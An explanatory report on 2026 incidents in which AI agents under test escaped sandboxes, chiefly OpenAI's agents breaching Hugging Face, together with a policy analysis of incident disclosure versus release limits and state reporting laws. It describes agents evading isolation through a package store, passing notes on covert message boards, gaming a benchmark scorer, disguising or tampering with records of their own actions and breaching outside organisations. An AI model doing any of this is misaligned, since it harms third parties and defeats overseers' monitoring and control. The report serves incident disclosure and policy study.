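# Mandatory disclosure of AI-agent cyber incidents versus restricting model releases

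## What is the dispute about?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code runner. The break-in started an argument about what governments should require of the companies that build these models. One possible rule would require companies to disclose attacks that their agents carry out. Another would limit which models companies may release and to whom. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued for the first rule and against the second on the CBS programme "Face the Nation" on 2 August 2026.

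CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) records one speaker making three claims: that limits on release do not work, that mandatory disclosure would let everyone learn from agent attacks, and that wider access to models would let defenders protect themselves. A person could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two, though on air they sounded like a single argument.

### Delangue's three claims

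Delangue made the claim about release limits in response to a question about the July attack. The interviewer, Margaret Brennan, described a federal policy that lets the government examine a model for 30 days before it reaches the market, and pointed out that this attack had happened earlier, during development. Delangue agreed and called the attack a clear example that preventing releases "doesn't really work". He added that concentrating models in a few organizations does not work either.

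The record mostly supports Delangue on the facts. According to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), OpenAI's August report attributed the incident mainly to a research model that the public could not use. But OpenAI's agents ran on more than one model. The Indian Express' *‘Unprecedented event’* lists GPT-5.6 Sol alongside a model for solving mathematical problems, and describes only the mathematical one as unreleased. In any case, no rule about releases would have stopped a company from testing its own model internally. This supports a narrower conclusion than Delangue's, because release restrictions may still reduce other risks even if they don't prevent incidents during internal testing.

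Brennan then asked about the "kill switch" bill, which would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Delangue repeated that the trouble had come from unreleased models. His answer missed part of the question, because a shutdown power, at least as Brennan described it, could be used before a model's release and so might apply to a test like the one in July.

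His case for compulsory disclosure rests on what he calls agent traces, which record what engineers asked an agent to do and each step it took. He said outsiders could use the traces to tell whether an attack came from a human mistake, a fault in the surrounding system or a mistake by the AI. A week earlier he had demanded the traces of the July attack from OpenAI alone, but on CBS he asked for a rule that would bind every company. The Next Web's *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks* compares the idea to data-breach notification laws, which require companies to disclose leaks of personal records.

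Hugging Face's position in July is probably the best evidence for this claim. Its staff used a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack to reconstruct the timeline and list the stolen credentials. Yet the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, acknowledged that nobody there knew which model had driven the agents. A victim can see what an agent did on the victim's machines, but the developer has the agent's instructions and the record of what it did before it reached those machines.

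A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users send it requests over the internet, so the provider can inspect those requests and refuse some of them. Guardrails are the training and filters that produce such refusals. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. People often call these models "open source", though the developer may keep the training data and methods private.

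When Hugging Face's responders sent the attackers' commands to hosted models for analysis, the models' guardrails blocked the requests, so the responders used an open-weight model on their own machines. Delangue argued from this that danger arises when powerful systems attack weak ones, and that open models remove this asymmetry. The next day he told CNBC much the same thing, that attackers "obviously don't respect any guardrails" (quoted in ECNS's *U.S.' restriction on Chinese open-source models access could risk falling behind rivals*, 2026) and that defenders need the same capabilities. In September he repeated to the UN Security Council that the danger is asymmetry, according to Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026).

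The company's written account was more careful than its chief executive's remarks on television. In it, the company advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Providers can also help defenders without publishing a model's parameters by giving vetted users a version with fewer refusals, an arrangement known as trusted access.

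Delangue has a commercial interest in the dispute because Hugging Face distributes open-weight models, and in September Nvidia announced that it would buy the company for $12.93 billion. He also has first-hand experience of the problem defenders face, because he was running Hugging Face when the agents broke into it.

### Reporting, public disclosure and what counts as an incident

Disclosure to the authorities and disclosure to the public are different acts with different effects, though Delangue mentioned them almost together. Reporting means telling a public authority, often in confidence, while public disclosure means telling everyone. The federal guidance of 16 October, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), lists reporting, public disclosure and telling the affected parties as separate practices. It comes from the US standards institute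 (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), and uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that the agencies ask developers to tell the public "where appropriate" and as early as feasible, which leaves much to the developer's judgment.

A candid incident report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that such a report helps a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Companies may therefore be more candid if their reports are confidential. But everyone will then learn from the incident, as Delangue wants, only if the authority receiving the reports passes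 the lessons on.

It also matters who has to disclose an attack. Delangue said that Hugging Face, the victim, had been obliged to tell the authorities and the public about the attack. He was asking for a disclosure duty on the company whose agents carry out an attack.

The dispute is also about what a company would have to disclose. The federal guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. The National Law Review's *When AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI is the source of a control incident. The attack on Hugging Face was both, but other incidents are only one or the other. In May and August 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa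 applications through a live State Department website because the practice form it was meant to fill in had failed to load. Nobody had instructed it to use the real site, but it didn't break into anything. A criminal who directs an agent to raid a company's servers causes a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident, because the agent is following instructions.

Delangue asked for disclosure of cyberattacks by agents. Of the two incidents, a rule worded that way would cover only the criminal's raid, and a rule about control incidents would cover only the visa forms.

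### The case for limiting release

The first objection to mandatory disclosure is that it comes after the harm, sometimes long after, because a company cannot disclose an incident it has not noticed. An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September, according to Hoefer, and the police heard about it in early October. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and alerted the FBI, according to a Reuters report cited by The Indian Express. Even if a law had required disclosure, OpenAI could not have reported the attack during the days when a warning would have been most useful.

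A limit on release applies before any misuse occurs, and for open-weight models there may be no later chance to act. A provider that learns people are misusing its hosted model can close accounts, tighten the filters or withdraw the model. Nobody can do this once thousands of people have copied a model's parameters. Delangue described the same property to Brennan as an advantage, because companies anywhere can modify, host and run an open model themselves once someone shares it. He told Fortune, in remarks that ECNS quotes, that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". Attackers could also use these models without permission and remove their guardrails.

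A government that holds a model back too long can later allow its release, but once it has let a dangerous model out, even a thorough incident report cannot recall the copies. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, takes this side of the argument. In a speech covered by MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, he said that the government must review powerful models before developers deploy them, and that voluntary testing is no substitute.

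This argument is strong where the capability is new. It is weaker where attackers can already download something about as good, because the limit then mostly burdens the people who obey it. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, made this point after the July attack when he wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how far a model exceeds what anyone can already download, which will differ for each model. The other large unknown is how much defenders lose while they wait.

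### Policies that a government can combine

A legislature could require disclosure, limit model releases, do both, or do neither, and most of these options have supporters. Delangue presented disclosure and release limits as alternatives, and much of the coverage followed him.

| | No legal limit on release | Legal limit on release |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty to disclose** | Delangue's position on CBS | No single proposal placed here; Congress would create this combination by passing both the Moran bill and the American AI Security Act |
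| **No duty to disclose** | US federal policy between 2 June and 9 October 2026 | The American AI Security Act |

The federal policy in the lower left began with an executive order of 2 June. The order invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. This review, which Brennan mentioned, is voluntary, and MeriTalk notes that the order expressly authorizes no licensing or preclearance. The Next Web observed that there was also no federal rule on reporting AI incidents when Delangue spoke.

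Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced with the New York Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November, would make review compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to certain powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment. MeriTalk describes only duties that apply before deployment, not a duty to report incidents afterwards. The bill by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require companies to report breaches to the Commerce Department within seven days. The two bills do not conflict, so a member of Congress could vote for both.

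The administration's position has also shifted. On 20 July, two weeks before the CBS interview, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the administration was weighing a ban on open-source models, which would have restricted releases. In October it moved towards mandatory disclosure instead. After Anthropic told officials about the visa applications and other incidents, the White House announced that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) point out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement left the penalties and means of enforcement unclear. The guidance that followed a week later was voluntary. Whether this amounts to a duty to disclose depends on how much one thinks a duty needs a sanction behind it.

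The table leaves out Delangue's third claim, because widening access is another separate choice. A government can leave model releases unrestricted without helping defenders get good models, or it can restrict public release while arranging trusted access for hospitals and power companies. In July, Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defenses, a form of wider access that no release law would require or forbid.

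### Where the harm comes from

People in this dispute often talk past each other because they have different culprits in mind.

One kind of harm comes from users who obtain a released model in the ordinary way and misuse it. This misuse is not limited to cyberattacks. On 30 July the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress wrote to Delangue about tools on Hugging Face's site that people had used to make intimate images of others without consent. It asked him which measures prevented this, and how responsibility was divided between Hugging Face, the operator of each tool and the developer of the underlying model. Release limits address misuse by users more directly than they address other harms.

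Another source of harm is an agent that exceeds its limits during internal use, meaning a developer's own testing and use of a model, before or after release. The July attack was of this kind. Internal use can be more dangerous than public use in one respect, because developers turn guardrails down to measure what a model can do. Exame reports that OpenAI had done so in the tests that led to the break-in. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* remarks that guardrails were a problem on both sides of the incident, in opposite directions. Restricting releases does not address this source of harm, and might add to it slightly if a developer keeps running a model internally while waiting for permission to release it.

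The culprit may also be someone who stole the model. An outsider may copy a model's parameters from the developer's servers, or may question a hosted model many thousands of times and train another model on the answers, which is called distillation. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes a House bill of 22 October that would have the standards institute work with companies on ways to detect and prevent distillation. Keeping a model unreleased makes distillation harder, because outsiders cannot question it, but does not protect the model's files. A thief who gets the parameters has much the same thing as someone who downloads an open-weight model, but the public may never learn that the copy exists.

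An agent working inside a developer's systems could also steal a model's parameters. In a passage about restricting what developers' own agents can access, the October guidance advises developers to pay particular attention to any channel through which copies of the parameters could leave.

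## What happened in the AI-agent break-ins of 2026, and how did they come to light?

### The test behind the Hugging Face attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI runs such tests before releasing a model to learn what it can do and which safeguards it will need. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report explaining how the test went wrong.

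For the test, OpenAI reduced its guardrails, including its classifiers, the filters that stop its products from carrying out high-risk hacking. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic reviews that OpenAI adds to its products. OpenAI relied instead on isolating each agent in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. The agents could install software only through Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog that OpenAI hosted on its own servers.

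Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few employees used it, and OpenAI never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already buy, played a smaller part. One GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, and others copied rows from private datasets.

### Warnings in May and June

Agents had been finding ways around the isolation since the spring. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that required online files it could not open. It tried to break into Artifactory to reach them but failed. Four days later, another agent, which lacked a different file, left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using Artifactory as a message board.

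By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Other agents got online that day by a second route. They found six Hugging Face users' access tokens that were already visible on the public internet and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

OpenAI's staff noticed some of the agents' activity. Around 26 May an internal team saw the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory to pass notes and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. A week later the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory offline, and on 5 July responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt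 the system, reported the flaw to JFrog and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how much the agents were communicating.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI has conceded that some of them could have led it to respond earlier.

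### The attack and what the agents took

On 8 July agents reached the internet again through Artifactory and built a new message board there. Two days later one of them found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to return confidential settings, including credentials. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands on a server. It took the agents under 13 hours to go from running code on a single machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

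According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and took full control of at least one underlying machine. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging. They downloaded four private code repositories and a 731-megabyte private file from CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but the proposal was closed without affecting the company's products.

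Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The agents also read some technical data about search queries, but the company found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or software packages. Hugging Face published these findings in a detailed timeline in late July, and Schneier (2026) reproduces its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

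Hugging Face's timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI says the compromise of Hugging Face's servers began on 11 July. The start dates differ because Hugging Face also counts the agents' preparations on another company's platform, where they had taken over a customer's application and used it as a base.

### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face detected the attack first. It uses language models to sort through security signals, and a combination of those signals exposed the intrusion. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, but Hugging Face wrote on 16 July only that it had detected them "earlier this week". The fixes it listed included an alert that would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

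The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. ExploitGym was still running at OpenAI. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's own network. Agents running on a third model, also internal, had regained administrator access there using material that earlier agents had left behind. Staff began shutting down the test that evening, but at first they saw no connection with Hugging Face.

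Stolen credentials linked the two companies' investigations. While cleaning up, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in their evidence, but neither company's clues made sense without the other's.

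OpenAI went public on 21 July, writing that its security team had discovered "this anomalous activity internally" (OpenAI, 2026), which reads as if OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face. According to the August report, however, the alert on 19 July concerned a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. If the agents had not also broken into OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken much longer to learn what they had done elsewhere.

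OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the reasoning agents write as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but it is OpenAI's own judgment about a system that was not running at the time.

The public accounts changed several times that summer. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are not a failure if each correction is dated, because readers can then see what a company knew and when. OpenAI dated its updates. But anyone who read nothing after the July announcement would have had the wrong idea of how OpenAI found out, and an idea of the agents' goals that later proved doubtful.

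### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the agents' behavior: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices and received more than a thousand unredacted records of agents at work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's report.

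They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks, starting on 8 July. OpenAI meant to keep them apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. The agents divided up the work, and one gave out hundreds of assignments. Hugging Face had referred to "the agent" throughout its timeline because it could see the attack arriving but not how many separate agents were behind it.

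OpenAI announced in July that the models broke in to obtain the solutions to the test, and Hugging Face had inferred the same motive from its logs. After investigating, Wijk and colleagues later concluded instead that the models were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

Their explanation starts with a mistake in the test. An ExploitGym task asks an agent to break into a target program in a specified way and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had received impossible tasks. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how the test generates its flags, so they could produce the right one for any task without solving it. But they wrongly expected the automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. Agents then broke into Hugging Face to look for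 records of other ExploitGym runs that might reveal how the scorer worked and how to fool it, but they found little of use. By the morning of 12 July many of the agents' runs had ended, and activity against Hugging Face fell.

This account of the motive is probably the best available, because the investigators could read the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another. But what an agent writes isn't a perfect guide to why it acts, and the investigators said only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the scorer. In all the accounts, the agents were trying to cheat on a test and nobody had told them to attack anyone.

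The accounts differ in tone when describing how the agents behaved. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase took part.

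At least 20% of the agents that the investigators studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and some succeeded. In about 7% of the records, an agent had disguised some of its actions as something else. All the disguised actions that the investigators saw were small and were meant to fool the scorer rather than people. The investigators could tell what the agents were doing from their written reasoning, which the agents showed no interest in altering. So the agent traces that Delangue demanded are still good evidence, but a company that handed over only the list of actions might unknowingly hand over a partly false one.

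The investigation was independent only within limits that OpenAI set. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That excluded the warnings in May, the later break-in at OpenAI and the company's response. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, although they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out and did not check its claims. The evidence that OpenAI learned of its agents' role on 20 July is therefore OpenAI's own statement, with some support from Hugging Face's side of the exchange.

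Even so, the investigation uncovered much that earlier statements had not conveyed. One of the investigators later wrote, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that they had read about agents leaving each other "notes" and had assumed the reports were garbled. Platformer observed that OpenAI had no obligation to publish in this much detail, or to give outsiders access at all.

### Break-ins by other developers' agents

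Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organizations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the breaches dated back to April and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. By October, Anthropic had disclosed at least four cases of its models hacking outside systems that year, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026).

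The Information revealed that one of Meta's models had broken into another company's systems during a test, and Meta confirmed the report in August. The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, Irregular, an outside firm that tests models for Meta, had set up the test wrongly and given the model internet access. The model exploited a flaw in a third-party service and changed something in the other company's internal systems. Meta has not named that company or said what the model changed.

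Google has also acknowledged unauthorized access by one of its models. Google, Meta and Anthropic all traced their cases to test environments that someone had accidentally left connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents broke out of theirs. The difference matters to anyone designing a sandbox but little to the organization attacked, since Meta's model attacked a real company once it had a connection.

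*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. This figure is secondhand, and an unauthorized action is not necessarily a break-in. But unlike the companies' announcements, it also accounts for the runs in which nothing went wrong.

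OpenAI disclosed more cases through the autumn. In late July it had described four outside accounts that its agents used in the Hugging Face attack, and a few more from other tests. On 25 September it said it had notified dozens of third parties that its models might have affected, and it later put the number at more than 100 organizations. Some agents had bypassed access controls or used exposed credentials. Others had used public wiki pages as message boards, and the pages had to be cleaned up. Separately, OpenAI apologized after one of its agents hacked an Australian government website.

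India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced on 15 October that AI models under test had entered the live systems of Indian organizations and read confidential records. None of the organizations had noticed the break-ins, and they learned of them from the developers. The developers had also told the authorities voluntarily, and CERT-In named neither them nor the victims. It also described a second group of cases, in which criminals had used freely available AI tools to break in for money and had carried out attacks in a few hours that once took days. Some victims who had not fully cleaned up their systems were attacked again within days.

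### Cases disclosed since late October

WorkOS, which makes tools for software developers, noticed on 30 October that someone was pulling customer records in bulk from one of its internal sales tools. According to the company's timeline in Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), the first confirmed access was on 25 October, and WorkOS told the public on 2 November. It learned the cause only when a security researcher came forward. The researcher had been running tests with ARTEX, a framework that lets AI agents probe systems for weaknesses, and said that an agent had escaped its sandbox. WorkOS published this explanation on 6 November.

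WorkOS, like Hugging Face, noticed and disclosed the intrusion before it knew the cause. The explanation had to come from whoever was running the agent, which this time was a single researcher rather than a frontier developer. If the researcher had kept quiet, the break-in might have been recorded as ordinary data theft. Intruders have also used ARTEX deliberately, including a China-linked group and an attacker who targeted South Korean banks.

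Anthropic was also a target. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported on 26 October that Cathedral, a security startup, said its agents had found paths into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in less than 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed limited access. Companies often invite such attacks to find their weak points, so this was a break-in only if Cathedral lacked permission.

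### The cases compared

The table leaves out the visa applications and the false police tip, which were not break-ins. A dash marks a detail that is not firmly established.

| Case | Date of event | When the developer or operator learned | Who found it | Public disclosure | Model released? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 9–13 July; servers compromised from 11 July | 20 July, after earlier warnings | Hugging Face; OpenAI later identified its agents | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | Mainly an unreleased model; also GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released | Credentials, four code repositories and other private data taken; five customer datasets accessed |
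| Three organizations (Anthropic) | From April | — | — | 30 July | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model | Unauthorized access; malicious package ran on 15 systems |
| Unnamed company (Meta, tested by Irregular) | By August | — | — | August, after a press report | Muse Spark 1.1, according to The Information | Changes to internal systems |
| Google's case | — | — | — | By October | — | Unauthorized access |
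| UK AI Security Institute tests | By September | — | The institute | By 20 September | — | Unauthorized online actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| More than 100 organizations notified (OpenAI) | — | During a review that was still under way in September | OpenAI | From 25 September | — | Controls bypassed, exposed credentials used, web pages altered |
| Australian government website, the Medicare portal (OpenAI) | — | — | — | By 16 October | — | Website hacked |
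| Indian organizations (developers unnamed) | — | — | The developers | 15 October, by CERT-In | Models under test | Confidential records read |
| WorkOS (a researcher using ARTEX) | 25–30 October | By 6 November | WorkOS; the researcher explained the cause | 2 November; AI cause on 6 November | — | Customer records taken |
| Anthropic's business systems (Cathedral) | By 26 October | — | Cathedral | 26 October | — | Limited access |

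The rows can't be added up because some of the Indian victims may also be among the hundred organizations OpenAI notified. OpenAI has not published a full list of those organizations, and CERT-In did not name any victims.

The date when the developer learned what its agents had done matters most for a disclosure rule, but that column has the most gaps. Hugging Face is the only case with a detailed public record of it, and even there the date is debatable. OpenAI gives 20 July, the day it had evidence that its agents were involved in the attack. A critic could point to 27 June, when responders already knew that ExploitGym agents were moving through the network, or to 26 May. The start date is also debatable, because agents were using other people's Hugging Face tokens in May, although OpenAI treats that as unrelated. For the Anthropic cases, there is a month for the earliest breach but no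 clear date of discovery, so nobody can tell from these dates whether the company knew and delayed disclosure or hadn't noticed.

### Manifold Security's ledger

Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company that specializes in AI, has tried to measure how companies disclose such events. It keeps a ledger of publicly reported cases in which an agent took a harmful action that its operator did not intend, a definition that excludes deliberate attacks by criminals. By 30 October the ledger held 59 cases from July 2025 to September 2026. The cases range from sandbox escapes to compromises of the software supply chain, so many may not be break-ins of the kind in the table. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports what the company found in them.

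The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of the 59 cases and gave the exact model and version in 12%. Manifold also listed "core details" of an agent's setup, such as its model, instructions and reasoning settings, and found that 92% of them had not been fully disclosed.

Manifold measures the delay from the agent's first action, not from when the company finds out. A company that took 65 days to notice an incident and five days to announce it would therefore count the same as one that noticed at once and said nothing for ten weeks. A legal deadline would affect the second company far more than the first. Disclosure of the Hugging Face attack seems quick by this measure, since the victim disclosed it seven days after 9 July and OpenAI did so after 12. Disclosure of the agents' use of Hugging Face tokens on 26 May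 seems slow, since OpenAI described it 92 days later, in its August report.

Manifold also has a business reason to find that agents are dangerous and their makers secretive, since it sells security to companies worried about AI. That doesn't make its figures wrong, but Manifold decided which details were "core" and how complete an explanation had to be to count as full disclosure. A stricter or looser reader could have reached a figure quite different from 24%. The finding on exact models depends less on judgment, because it only requires checking whether an announcement gives the version.

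### Why nobody knows how many cases stay hidden

A case enters a public ledger only after somebody has noticed the intrusion, recognized that an AI agent was behind it, and made it public. The Indian organizations noticed nothing. WorkOS saw the intrusion but could not tell that an escaped agent had caused it. Meta's case became public after journalists learned of it. The ledger lists the 59 cases that met all three conditions, but the total number of cases could be 80 or several thousand.

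The count also depends on how hard companies look. On 20 September, Cross could list five known cases across OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Within weeks, OpenAI alone reported notifying more than 100 organizations. The jump came from OpenAI searching its records and telling people what it found, so it is little evidence of whether agents were misbehaving more often than before. For the same reason, a developer that investigates thoroughly and publishes everything will look worse in such a count than one that does neither.

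The ledger's median disclosure delay of 70 days is probably too short, even for cases that eventually come out. An incident from September 2026 could appear in the October edition only if someone disclosed it within about 60 days, and slower disclosures would have to wait for a later edition. The median also leaves out cases that are never disclosed. If there were one such case for every public one, the median for all of them would be at least as long as the longest delay in the ledger.

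Statisticians can sometimes estimate a hidden total by comparing two independently compiled lists. If nearly every case on one list is also on the other, few are likely to be missing from both. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies in a separate study, which provides some material for a second list. But the method fails if cases on one list are more likely than others to be on the second, as they almost certainly are when both lists depend on what the same few companies notice and choose to share. Incidents would also have to be defined the same way in both lists. Manifold has 59 for the whole industry, while OpenAI's notifications would add more than 100 if each organization notified counted as a separate incident.

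The British institute's result avoids some of these problems because it starts from a known number of runs and counts the bad ones. Developers could publish a similar figure for their own tests by reviewing a random sample of runs and reporting how many went outside their limits. That figure would still miss whatever the reviewers failed to recognize and would cover only agents that a developer was watching. As a partial step in this direction, METR has proposed that AI companies systematically log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

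## Which AI-agent break-ins must be reported under current law?

Most laws on reporting cyber incidents apply to the organization that suffered the break-in. Legislators could assume that the intruder was a criminal who would not report the attack. But an AI developer whose agent breaks into another company has a legal department and a record of the agent's instructions, and it can usually explain the attack better than the victim can. Even so, probably no American law required OpenAI to tell anyone about the attack on Hugging Face.

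According to a Reuters explainer that CNA carried in September, no single federal law is aimed at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that discovers alarming behavior in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless it also involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under a reporting rule for the developer's industry.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to report incidents, but only to state agencies, and very few events trigger the requirement.

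### Three state laws with one definition

Of the three laws, only the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) was in force in July. It took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 five days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

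All three laws apply to frontier developers, which they define as those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue is a "large" frontier developer and has extra duties.

The laws share a definition of "critical safety incident", the event that a developer must report. An event qualifies if it fits any one of four categories:

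1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's parameters, or alters or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

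A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share value does not count as damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft.

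| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force from** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| **Deadline** | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
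| **Content of report** | Date, reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain statement, whether it involved internal use | Same | Same |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| **Annual summary of incidents begins** | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

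The Illinois penalties come from a law firm summary, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The California and New York penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty.

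These duties cover unreleased models. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to third parties, but its incident rule applies to any of the developer's frontier models. The states' reporting forms include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. So the fact that most of the agents ran on an unreleased model would not have exempted OpenAI from the California duty.

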